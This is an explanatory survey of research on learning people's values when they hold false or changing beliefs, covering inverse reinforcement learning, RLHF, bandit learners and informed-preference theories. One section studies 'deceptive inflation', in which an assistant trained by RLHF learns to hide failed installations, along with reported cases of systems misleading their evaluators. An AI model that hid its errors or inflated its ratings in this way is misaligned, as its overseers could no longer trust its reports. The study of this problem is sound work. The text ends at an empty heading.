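Suppose the noodle shop is closed, and a woman takes a long route past it before eating at the café. Say she would take this route with probability 0.9 if she prefers noodles and thinks the shop is open, and 0.1 otherwise. If the observer starts out thinking that each of those two things has an independent 50% chance of being true, then:

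P(prefers noodles | route) = (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.83

An observer who assumed she knew the shop was closed would stay at 0.5, because whether she liked noodles would then not affect her route. But the 0.83 depends heavily on the observer's initial beliefs. If he had thought there was only a 10% chance that she believed the shop was open, he would have ended at 0.64.

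The method also covers people who give in to temptation. It divides the value of a reward that arrives after a delay d by 1 + kd, so a doughnut counts for much more when the shop is a few steps away. In one test, a person ate doughnuts on two days out of three, and on the third reached the café by a long detour around the doughnut shop. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version that didn't model temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as random.

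To check whether such inferences are reasonable, Evans and colleagues asked people to make the same inferences. Of 50 people who saw the same three days, 54% thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that most people would reach the program's conclusion. In another experiment, 71 people wrote explanations of a single route without being told what the walker knew. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the three most likely kinds of explanation were the same for people and the program. Because the walker was fictional and had no real preferences, the experiments show only that the program's inferences are somewhat like people's.

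### Learning the beliefs first

If the observer already knows what someone is trying to do, her mistakes are evidence about her beliefs. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built a method on this idea for people who misunderstand how a machine's controls work. They assume that she follows the softmax rule, but works out the value of each action from her own picture of its consequences:

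Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T̂(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

Here T̂ is the probability she gives to reaching situation s′ if she takes action a in situation s, R is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and V is the value of continuing from s′. In the first stage, the observer watches her attempt tasks with a known R and looks for the T̂ that makes her actions most likely. In the second, he keeps that T̂ and uses her actions on other tasks to find an unknown R.

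One known task isn't enough, because she might believe that every button leads straight to the target, which would explain any choice she made. Several tasks with different targets rule this out. The observer can also assume that she expects only results that some button could really produce.

The same two stages could help with the rent-cap voter who overestimates the cap's chance of working. A researcher offers her two ways to win a prize. She can bet that a rent cap in a distant city will make housing affordable there, or she can enter a random draw. She bets on the cap until the draw's chance of winning rises above 0.7, which suggests that she gives the cap a 0.7 chance of working. If she expects caps to work equally well at home, her vote for one there shows only that she values the status quo at less than 0.7, not that she values it at less than 0.3, the cap's true chance.

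Reddy and colleagues first tested the two-stage method on simulated users of a 7 × 7 grid whose controls were scrambled, so that a user who pressed "left" might move down. The method recovered the users' rewards accurately, but ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which relies on the assumption that users understand the controls, did not. Estimating rewards and beliefs together from the same behaviour worked better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate rewards from beliefs.

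They then asked 12 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a video game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing site. The players crashed often, and their actions made more sense if they thought the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers used this estimate of the players' beliefs to build an assistant that worked out where a player expected each action to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually take it there. Players landed successfully much more often with this help. They also agreed more strongly that the game carried out their intended actions, with an average rating of 5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.75 without help.

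That is good evidence that the assistant helped, but weaker evidence that it had identified the players' beliefs. The assistant also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped even a player who understood the game perfectly. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know how something works but plan with a simpler picture because the real one is too hard to use. They tested the second stage, inferring unknown rewards, only on simulated users.

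In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Wei, Zeng and colleagues returned to estimating rewards and beliefs together. They add an assumption about how accurate the person's beliefs are. Their program looks for the rewards and beliefs that maximise the average of:

log P(action | rewards, beliefs) + λ · log P(what happened next | beliefs)

The first term favours explanations that fit what the person did, and the second favours beliefs that would have predicted what followed. λ sets the weight of the second term. A very large λ comes close to assuming that people's expectations are accurate. With λ at 0, the program can't distinguish a high reward from an exaggerated hope of getting one. Wei and colleagues say that their assumption reduces this ambiguity only "to some extent".

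Their main aim was to control simulated robots better than the leading alternatives, and their program did. They found that it worked reliably when they assumed the expert's beliefs were highly accurate, so the result is weak evidence about people who are badly mistaken. For the voter, a large λ would pull the estimate of her belief towards 0.3, and the observer would again underestimate how much she values the status quo.

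### Comparing unfinished events

People can also reveal what they want by judging another agent's behavior. A person might watch two short recordings of a robot and say which she prefers. Each recording is a *partial trajectory*, a sequence of situations and actions that stops before the task is over. Her answer may depend on what she thinks would happen next, and she may be wrong about that.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three theories of how people make such choices. Each gives a recording a score, and people tend to choose the higher one:

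- The *partial return* adds up the rewards in the recording: Σ r(s, a).
- The *cumulative advantage* adds up how much each action falls short of the best one available: Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)].
- The *bootstrapped return* adds up the rewards and then adds the value the person gives to the final situation: Σ r(s, a) + V(s_T).

They illustrate the difference with a robot looking for treasure. The robot starts in cell 2 of a row of seven cells. The treasure, in cell 7, is worth 10, and each step subtracts 1. In recording A, the robot takes one step left, to cell 1. In recording B, it takes two steps right, to cell 4. One person knows there is a wall at each end of the row. Another wrongly thinks the row wraps around, so that a robot leaving cell 1 on the left would reappear in cell 7. She therefore thinks cell 1 is one step from the treasure and worth 9, when it is six steps away and worth 4.

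| Score | Knows about the walls: A | B | Thinks the row wraps: A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

If people chose by partial return, both would prefer A, even the one who knows it leads away from the treasure, which is hard to believe. Marklund and Van Roy also point to earlier experiments in which programs built on the assumption of partial return ended up learning the rewards people anticipated, as if people had been looking ahead.

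The other two scores both predict that the mistaken person chooses A and the other person chooses B, but they lead a learner to different conclusions. Suppose a learner uses cumulative advantage, knows about the walls, and assumes that everyone else does too. If someone thinks a step left is the best move, the learner can explain this only by supposing that she wants something at the left end, so it mistakes her false belief for a goal she doesn't have.

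A learner can use the bootstrapped return to estimate the reward r and the value V separately, without requiring V to match the real map. It can tell them apart because r counts every time the robot earns it, while V counts only once, at the end. The mistaken person dislikes each extra step the robot spends waiting in cell 1, because it delays the treasure. If she valued the cell for its own sake, she would like recordings in which the robot waited there. The learner therefore gives cell 1 a high V and no special reward.

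Recordings that end in the same place make this even clearer. The robot can reach cell 1 in one step, or in three by going right and then left twice. The scores are −1 + 9 and −3 + 9, so the 9 cancels out and her choice depends only on the penalty for the steps. A survey could likewise ask the rent-cap voter to compare two accounts of a city's past decade, one with high rents and one with a shortage, that leave the city in the same state. Her opinion of what rent caps do should not affect her answer.

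### The theorem and its limits

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two axioms. The first is that some reward function r describes the person's preferences over never-ending trajectories and lotteries over them, meaning she prefers the lottery with the higher expected total reward as the discount factor approaches 1.

The second axiom connects those preferences to her choices between recordings. It assumes she has a fixed picture of how events would continue, made up of a decision rule and the probabilities of each action's possible results. She prefers one recording to another exactly when she would prefer the never-ending lottery that starts with it and continues according to her picture. The picture can be false, but in it, the robot's starting point must not affect how often each situation occurs in the long run.

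If both axioms hold, then by the theorem some pair of functions r and V explains all her choices between recordings through the bootstrapped return. In every such pair, r correctly describes her preferences over never-ending trajectories.

The proof shows where the false belief goes. Let r̄ be the average reward per step that she expects in the long run. Her choices then follow the score:

Σ [r(s, a) − r̄] + Ṽ(s_T)

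Ṽ is the value of the final situation, measured relative to that average. A false belief can change r̄ and Ṽ, but not r. Subtracting r̄ takes the same amount off every step, so it doesn't affect the comparison between two trajectories that both go on forever. If she thought a robot entering cell 1 would be stuck there forever, the robot's starting point would affect its whole future, r̄ would no longer be the same everywhere, and the theorem would not apply.

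The method was tested on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One knew about the walls, and the other thought the grid wrapped around. The program recovered the same goal from both, although they made different choices. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than a person would answer about a grid of 25 squares. Learning was slower when the simulated people gave more weight to the future, and faster when all the recordings ended in the same place.

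Both simulated people followed the bootstrapped return, apart from random errors. Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what would happen if people used a different score. The table shows whether a learner with unlimited data, and a correct map where it needs one, would recover the right goals:

| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
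|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped return is the safest assumption, but it fails when people with false beliefs compare each action with the best one available. The false belief then affects the score at every step, so V can't account for it. In the treasure example, the learner would conclude that moving left from cell 1 earns 0 and moving right earns −2, and the robot would push against the wall forever. The method's success with real people therefore depends on which score they use, and Marklund and Van Roy didn't test that.

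### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

The person watching the robot may be wrong about what would happen next, but she can see what it has done so far. People who judge an AI system's work often can't see what the system has done. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, people compare examples of a system's behaviour. A program infers a reward function from their answers, and the system then learns to maximise that reward. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when these people see only part of the behaviour and have to guess the rest.

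Suppose an assistant can try to install some software, with an even chance of success. Success is worth 6 to the user. A failure that the assistant reports is worth −5, and one that it hides is worth −6 because she has to find the fault herself. Not trying is worth 0. She can see from a log when an installation has succeeded, but an empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. She considers these equally likely, so she rates an empty log at −3.

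Average value of reporting errors: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5

Average value of hiding errors: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0

Average rating for hiding errors: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−3) = 1.5

Reporting errors gets an average rating of 0.5, which is its true value, but hiding them gets a higher rating, so training teaches the assistant to hide them. The person rating the logs has the same values throughout, and her ratings are sensible given what she believes. Reporting would get the better rating only if she thought that more than five out of six empty logs meant a hidden failure.

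Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The system's behaviour makes people overestimate its work more than the best behaviour would, and gets a better rating. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which the system does worse work to stop people underestimating it. For example, it might produce a long log that the user doesn't want to read, because she would think it had skipped the job if the log were short.

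They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever training produces behaviour that gets the best possible ratings but isn't the best behaviour, provided that the best behaviour doesn't also get top ratings and that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. The reason is simple. For any behaviour:

average rating − average true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

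The trained behaviour has a higher rating and a lower true value than the best behaviour, so the left-hand side is larger. Either the overestimate must have grown, which is deceptive inflation, or the underestimate must have shrunk, which is overjustification. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

The theorem assumes that training works perfectly and that people follow the softmax rule, and Lang and colleagues tested their examples only on simulated evaluators. But there is evidence from real people that the problem exists. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled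 people into overrating the models' answers and computer code when those people had too little time or expertise to check them.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If a learner knew that the evaluators thought the hand was holding the ball, it could infer that they approved of grasping. But Lang and colleagues found that even with such knowledge and unlimited feedback, the learner can't distinguish two sets of values if, given the evaluator's beliefs, both give the same expected result for everything she might see. For instance, a successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant would have hidden any errors. The learner therefore can't tell from her feedback whether she would value the two successes differently, and if it guessed wrong, it could still end up hiding errors.

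In four simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three successes to luck, because under their theory the feedback was not enough to determine the best behaviour.

They also prove that when the feedback does leave only one answer, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate's results on misspecified models sound much less hopeful, but the two groups measure error differently. Lang and colleagues measure it relative to the size of all the values involved, while Skalse and Abate check whether it changes the ranking of options. The mistake about the homeowner's warm rooms is small by the first measure but serious by the second.

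Fully describing an evaluator's beliefs would require a probability for every sequence of events that could have produced what she sees, which nobody could write down. Lang and Forré propose describing her beliefs through a few features that she cares about. Her rating of a piece of work is then the sum of how much she likes each feature, weighted by how strongly she believes the feature is present.

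In one of their examples, the features of computer code are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose the evaluator's weights for these are −10, −3, 1 and 5. She rates one valid program 5 because she misses a vulnerability in it. A learner that assumes she noticed the vulnerability, and has worked out from other ratings that she gives validity 5, infers that she gives vulnerabilities a weight of 0. For a learner that accounts for her mistake, the rating is no evidence about that weight. If she then spots a vulnerability in another valid program and rates it −5, the second learner can infer the correct weight, −10, even though she is still wrong about the first program.

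Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. Suppose the learner knows which features the evaluator believes each example has. It can infer her values exactly if adding and subtracting multiples of those believed features can reproduce the real features of everything the system might do. She can be wrong about many examples, as long as she sometimes recognises each thing that matters.

The learner still needs to know the person's beliefs, or at least have a broader model that can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. If the feedback leaves only one answer in the broader model, that answer is correct. But a broader model may leave more answers open.

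They suggest finding one by using the internal representations of large AI models, which may contain the features that people care about. This proposal is preliminary, and the paper is purely theoretical. Such a model would need to represent people's mistakes as well as the facts, because a model that included the vulnerability in the first program and treated the evaluator as aware of it would again lead to the conclusion that she didn't mind it.

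## What can be learned from someone who is still learning?

The simplest methods of accounting for a person's false beliefs assume that those beliefs stay the same while someone observes her. But the rent-cap voter turned against the cap because a study lowered her estimate of its chance of working from 0.7 to 0.3. An observer who knows her first estimate but not about the study would infer from her first vote that the status quo is worth less than 0.7 to her, and from her second that it is worth more than 0.7. Because both can't be true if her values are fixed, he would conclude that she votes erratically or that her values have changed.

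If his model allows for random mistakes, he may not notice a problem. Under the softmax rule, one vote for and one against fit best if she is indifferent, so he estimates that she values the status quo at 0.7. He then expects her to oppose a builders' subsidy with a 0.6 chance of working, but she supports it because she values the status quo at 0.5.

People who know they are watching a learner seem to distinguish its goals from its knowledge. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), researchers collected 264 statements from people who watched a computer agent learn to navigate a grid of tiles. Of these, 23 were about the agent's goals, such as avoiding the ice, and 36 were about what it knew, such as which tiles it had learned not to step on. The counts don't show whether those statements were accurate.

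### Bounds from changing beliefs

If the observer measures the voter's belief each time she votes, the change helps him. She supports the cap when its chance of working is higher than the value she gives the status quo, so each vote puts a limit on that value. Suppose her belief changes twice more after the study:

| Chance she gives the cap | Her vote | Possible value of the status quo |
|---|---|---|
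| 0.7 | For | 0 to 0.7 |
| 0.3 | Against | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.6 | For | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 0.45 | Against | 0.45 to 0.6 |

If s is the value of the status quo, then in general:

highest belief at which she votes against ≤ s ≤ lowest belief at which she votes for

If her belief had stayed at 0.7, a thousand votes for the cap would have shown only that s is below 0.7. A voter who keeps learning can therefore reveal more about her values than one whose belief stays fixed. A new belief narrows the range of possible values for s only if it falls inside that range, so a vote for the cap at a belief of 0.9 would have added nothing. If her beliefs were scattered at random between 0 and 1, nine votes would leave a range about 0.2 wide on average, and nineteen about 0.1.

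The argument needs several conditions:

- Her values stay the same throughout.
- The observer knows her belief at the time of each vote.
- She votes for the option with the higher expected utility, not at random or for strategic reasons.
- She expects the status quo to last if the cap fails to pass.
- She still thinks the cap can lead only to affordable housing or a shortage.

Some conditions can fail slightly without making the inference much worse. For example, if the observer's measurements of her beliefs may be wrong by up to 0.05, the range inferred from the first two votes widens from 0.3–0.7 to 0.25–0.75.

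A drift in her values is more serious. Suppose she reads the study and also grows attached to her neighbourhood, so that s rises from 0.5 to 0.8. She votes for the cap and then against it, as before, and the observer again concludes that s is between 0.3 and 0.7. That was true at the first vote but is false now. He would expect her to support a subsidy with a 0.75 chance of working, but she would oppose it.

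The third vote shows that he was mistaken, because no fixed value is both below 0.7 and above 0.75. A voter with fixed values who meets the other conditions never opposes a measure at a higher belief than one at which she supported it. So testing whether her values are fixed requires measurements of her beliefs as well as her votes. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the subsidy had had a 0.9 chance of working, she would have supported it, and the observer would have kept believing that s was below 0.7.

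### Learning by trying

The voter learned from a study of other cities. People also learn by trying things, and then a choice can be an experiment.

Suppose the city can adopt the cap for a year, see for certain whether it works, and drop it without cost if it doesn't. The voter cares equally about this year and next year, values the status quo at 0.5, and gives the cap a 0.4 chance of working. Rejecting it gives her 0.5 in each year, or 1 in total. Trying it gives her:

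0.4 + (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 1.1

She votes for the cap even though she thinks it is the worse option for this year. An observer who ignores the value of finding out infers that s is below 0.4, while one who accounts for it infers only that s is below 2p/(1 + p), where p is her belief. This second bound is 0.57, which is consistent with the true value of s.

Researchers study this kind of learning with *bandit problems*, named after slot machines. A person repeatedly chooses among several options whose average rewards she doesn't know at first. She learns about an option only by choosing it, so she has to balance trying options to learn more against choosing the one that seems best. Rawat and Rust describe the same tension in Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the right values only if it keeps trying every action, but a learner that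 already knew the values would have no reason to do that.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of someone who tries several film genres before deciding that she enjoys thrillers most. She is learning what she likes, and she experiences the reward herself each time she watches a film. In their model, only her estimate of her reward function changes while the true function stays fixed, so they too assume fixed preferences.

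The rent-cap voter already knows how she feels about affordable housing and shortages, but she is still learning what a measure does. The same mathematics can describe her and the film viewer, but an observer would learn different things from each. He might learn how much the film viewer likes thrillers, and that the cap is worth 0.3 to the voter, given its true chance of working. That value is her informed preference about a measure, and it goes out of date if caps start to work better. He wouldn't learn from it how she ranks housing outcomes. The voter may also never get a clear reward from the cap, since rents can fall for many other reasons, so the model fits films better than public policy.

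### Copying a learner's last choice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can work out from the viewer's choices alone. The observer sees which film she picks each evening but not how much she enjoys it.

They first assume only that she doesn't go on making costly mistakes. Her *regret* is the total reward she misses by not always choosing the best option:

regret = Σₜ [R(best option) − R(option chosen at time t)]

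She is a *no-regret learner* if this total grows more slowly than the number of choices, so that the average per choice falls towards zero. Suppose thrillers are worth 1 to her, comedies 0.6 and documentaries 0. She watches a documentary, a comedy, a thriller and another comedy, and after that only thrillers. Her total regret is 1 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.8, which averages 0.018 per evening over a hundred evenings.

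To find her favourite, the observer can guess each evening that her last choice is the best. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, his first guess, which is arbitrary, adds at most 1 to his total error. Every later guess repeats her previous choice, so it falls short of the best option by as much as that choice did. His total error is therefore at most 1 plus her regret, which is 2.8 here. He doesn't need to know how she learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the method to a learner who moves between situations. The observer copies her last action in each situation, and his total error is at most the number of situations plus her regret.

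But he can't count on learning how strongly she prefers her favourite. Suppose she watches a thriller every evening. She has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and the other two genres 0, or if all three are worth 1/3. Her choices are identical in the two cases, so any estimate he makes is far from the truth in at least one of them, however many evenings he observes her. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can recover strength of preference from every no-regret learner. For the same reason, no method can always predict how often she would choose each genre if she chose by the softmax rule.

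This limitation matters in practice because people's favourites aren't always available. If the thrillers run out, an observer who knows only that she likes them best can't tell whether she would rather watch a comedy or go to bed.

### Learning from mistakes that continue

A person who keeps choosing worse options now and then gives the observer more to go on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model her with the softmax rule, but let her apply it to her current estimates of the rewards:

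P(a at time t) ∝ exp(β · R̂ₜ(a))

Here R̂ₜ(a) is her estimate at time t of how much she likes option a, and β measures how reliably she picks the option she thinks best. They also assume that the total error in her estimates grows more slowly than the number of choices. Her choices then settle into a stable mixture, in which she picks an option less often the less she likes it.

The observer counts how often she has chosen each option and works backwards:

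R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) · log(share of a / share of b)

He includes her early choices, when her estimates were poor, and relies on later choices to outnumber them. Suppose β is 2 and thrillers are worth 1, comedies 0.5 and documentaries 0. Once she knows this, she chooses them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. For her first 50 evenings, however, she knows nothing and chooses each genre equally often. If her choices match these probabilities exactly, the observer estimates the difference in value between thrillers and documentaries as:

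| Evenings watched | Estimated difference | True difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 1 |

Averaging therefore works in the long run, but it can be badly wrong for someone who has only recently learned what she likes. An observer who knew when she stopped learning could do better by ignoring the first 50 evenings.

He also needs to know β to get the sizes of the differences right, but not to get their order right. The guarantee holds only after she has tried every option, and it is weak when she rarely picks one of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, since a person would need perfect estimates of the rewards to follow it exactly.

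They leave open two conjectures about how well an observer can predict this kind of learner's long-run choice probabilities. They measure the error by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. When the learner always faces the same n options, they conjecture that some method can keep the total error over T choices to at most a constant times β√(nT). When she moves between situations, they conjecture a similar limit, in which √T is multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of situations and actions.

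Proving either conjecture would also establish a limit on how far the observer's guess about her favourite could fall short. The averaging result already gives such a limit indirectly, since his guess falls short by at most twice his largest error about a reward. But unlike the conjectured limits, this one gets worse when she rarely chooses some option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also leave open whether their results hold when rewards vary by chance, as when she enjoys the same kind of film on some evenings and not on others.

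### Using what is known about how she learns

The observer can sometimes learn how strongly a no-regret learner prefers her favourite if he knows her method of learning. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, he asked whether an observer could find the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning" (quoted in Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021, *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*).

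They show that he can for some methods. One is *successive elimination*, in which the learner tries all the remaining options in turn and drops an option once its average reward falls too far behind the best. The shortfall she tolerates shrinks as her evidence grows. If she plans T choices in total, then after n tries of each option it is:

2 · √(2 log T / n)

The moment she gives up on an option therefore shows roughly how much worse it is than the best. With 10,000 choices planned, an option she drops after 200 tries is about 0.61 worse, and one she drops after 1,000 tries is about 0.27 worse. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the viewer who watched only thrillers from the start was not using this method. If the observer knows the form of her rule but not the exact shortfall she tolerates, he can still tell that one option is, say, twice as far behind the best as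 another.

Guo and colleagues also prove that if a learner tries an option n times, an observer generally can't expect to estimate its value with an error much smaller than 1/√n, whatever method the learner uses. An efficient learner abandons bad options quickly, which is good for her but leaves the observer with less evidence about them.

Some sensible learners choose in a way that reveals only which option they like best. Suppose the film viewer decides in advance to pick genres at random for a month and then stick with the one she enjoyed most. She could do quite well this way. But she stops exploring on the same day whether the other genres were nearly as good or unbearable, so the observer learns nothing about how much less she likes them.

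Guo and colleagues tested their estimates in simulations and on battery charging, where engineers often use such algorithms to choose their next experiment. An observer can reasonably know the method in that setting, but usually has to guess it when the learner is a person.

An earlier paper, *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019), infers rewards from an agent's behaviour by assuming that the agent gets better over time, rather than that it learns by a particular method. In the paper's example, Alice practises a board game against her grandfather until she can beat him. He isn't an expert, so she needs only a few games to reach his level. Bob watches her but shares no language with either of them. He might mistake her remaining errors for part of the game's aim if he assumed that she was playing as well as possible. By asking what her changes of strategy were improving,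 he might instead work out the aim and play better than she does. In computer experiments, Jacq and colleagues found that an observer could outperform the agent it had watched.

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that people make mistakes as they learn, so they don't improve steadily. Their method describes the learner's behaviour by a set of adjustable numbers, and assumes that she shifts them in the direction that would raise her expected reward fastest. The observer then looks for the rewards that best explain the shifts.

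Suppose a driver is learning a circuit and cares about speed and safety, with unknown weights w₁ and w₂. Cornering one unit faster adds 3 points of speed and costs 1 point of safety. Braking one unit earlier costs 1 point of speed and adds 2 points of safety. Her habits should then change in proportion to:

Cornering speed: 3w₁ − w₂

Earlier braking: −w₁ + 2w₂

If she starts cornering 1 unit faster and braking 3 units earlier, the solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, so she cares twice as much about a point of safety as about a point of speed. The observer learns only this ratio unless he also knows how quickly she adjusts.

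Ramponi and colleagues say that their method is less affected than Jacq's when learning isn't steady. But it still assumes that the learner changes her habits in a direction that serves her aims. If she overestimates how much safety she gains by braking early, she will brake earlier than her values justify, and the observer will overestimate how much she cares about safety. The same problem arises with the rent-cap voter if the study she read was wrong, because changing her vote then took her further from what she wanted.

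In the most recent work on the problem, the aim is to recover what the learner currently believes instead of the true rewards. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, study learners who choose each option with roughly the probability that it is the best one, given their uncertain beliefs. In one version of the method, the difference between the values she expects from options A and B is:

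σ_A · z(q_A) − σ_B · z(q_B)

Here q is the probability that she chooses an option, z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and σ is how uncertain she is about the option's value. The observer can calculate σ from how many times she has tried the option, provided he knows how uncertain she was at the start and how much the rewards vary.

Suppose she chooses A 70% of the time and B 30%, and that her initial uncertainty and the variation in rewards both have a standard deviation of 1. If she has tried A 15 times and B 3 times, she expects A to be better by 0.39. If she has tried each 99 times, the same percentages imply a difference of only 0.10, because someone with that much experience who still often chooses B must think the options are close.

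The method works only while she is still exploring. If she has tried each option 99 times and chooses B 1% of the time, she expects A to be better by 0.47. If she chooses B 0.1% of the time, she expects A to be better by 0.62. In either case, the observer would probably see B at most once in a hundred choices. To estimate q, he also needs many choices made with the same beliefs. Petriconi and colleagues arranged this in one set of simulations by letting the learner update her beliefs only after every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices. Someone who votes once a year provides far less evidence, so asking her what she believes is more practical.

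### Helping someone who is still learning

An observer who acts on what he infers can also change what the person learns. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that helps a person who doesn't yet know what she likes. In each round she suggests an option, and the robot either accepts her suggestion or picks something else. She experiences the result, but the robot sees only her suggestions.

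The robot can do harm if it assumes that she already knows her preferences. Suppose she knows that comedies are worth 0.5 to her, and she tries a thriller for the first time. Thrillers please her eight times out of ten, giving a reward of 1 when they do and 0 when they don't. If this one disappoints her, she suggests comedies from then on, because they have the better record so far. A robot that gives her whatever she suggests most often keeps choosing comedies. She never finds out that she likes thrillers better, and her suggestions seem to confirm that the robot is right.

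Copying her last choice worked for Abdel Sadek and colleagues because they assumed her regret was low, but it isn't low here. A better helper would occasionally serve every option, but less and less often over time, and otherwise follow the suggestion she makes most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair then eventually settles on the best option, as long as she most often suggests the option with the best record so far.

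They tested how much the robot's assumption matters by simulating people who chose among four options. One simulated person usually picked the option with the best record and occasionally picked at random. After five of her choices, an observer who knew how she learned typically rated her true values 1.6 times as likely as before watching her. An observer who assumed that she already knew her preferences, and strayed from them only at random, typically rated her true values only 0.8 times as likely as before, so watching her made his estimate worse. The same assumption also made the estimate worse for two of the other four kinds of learner.

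The difference also affected the help she received. Over 50 rounds, each with a reward of 1 or 0, a robot with the right model of her learning raised her total reward by about 2, while one that assumed she already knew what she liked lowered it by about 4.

Chan and colleagues also found that the people who learn best on their own aren't always the easiest to help. Suppose someone repeats her last choice if she enjoyed it and switches if she didn't. With two options that please her 80% and 50% of the time, she will choose the worse one 29% of the time indefinitely. But her next suggestion always reveals whether she enjoyed the last choice, so a robot that understands her rule can work out everything she has experienced and choose as well as the best possible learner would. In their simulations, this person and her robot missed a total reward of 3.5 over 50 rounds, compared with 3.2 for the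 best learner acting alone.

A robot that accounts for a person's learning can still fail if its model of how she learns is wrong. A robot that assumed the repeat-or-switch rule made the person who usually followed the best record slightly worse off. But a robot trained to help that person also improved the results of the three other kinds of imperfect learner, so the model doesn't always have to be exact. None of these learners were real people, and Chan and colleagues call the lack of realistic models of human learning a significant limitation of their work.

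## Should a value learner follow present choices or better-informed ones?

An assistant that has worked out what a person wants and where her beliefs are wrong must still decide which of her preferences to serve. Suppose the rent-cap voter asks an AI assistant to answer the city's consultation for her. She values the status quo at 0.5 and gives the cap a 0.7 chance of working, so she wants to say yes. The assistant knows that the true chance is 0.3 and that she would say no if she knew this.

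### The case for informed preferences

Several philosophers have held that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew more. Richard Brandt proposed testing a desire by asking whether it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. The extra step matters because a fully informed voter would not want to read a study of rent caps, since she would already know what was in it, but she might well want the real voter to read it.

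Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but disappoint him. He would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was, and Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for this sense in which Fred wants box B.

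A comment posted under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, apparently by Yudkowsky himself, describes how a machine might work out a volition. It separates what the person ultimately values from what she believes, puts its own more accurate beliefs in place of hers, and runs her decision again. In terms of the expected-utility rule:

informed EU(a) = Σₓ p*(x | a) · u(x)

Here u is still the voter's own utility, and p* is the machine's probability. At p* = 0.3, the cap is worth less to her than the status quo, so her informed preference is to reject it. Getting this answer depends on the machine's estimate of her utilities. If the machine had inferred from her support for the cap that she values the status quo at less than 0.3, it would use the right probability and still conclude that she would support the cap.

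Yudkowsky's full proposal would correct people's wants as well as their factual beliefs. He wanted a powerful AI to act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. In one of his examples, Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, so the machine has to judge which of Fred's wants to trust.

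Yudkowsky uses *distance* to mean how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person's present self. Fred would accept the point about the diamond at once, so the distance is short. At long distances, the present self could not understand the conclusion. Yudkowsky therefore gives distant future selves more power to stop something than to demand it. If they placed a huge value on cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow, he would take that as a reason not to destroy cheesecakes, but not as a reason to fill people's lives with them.

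### Which informed self?

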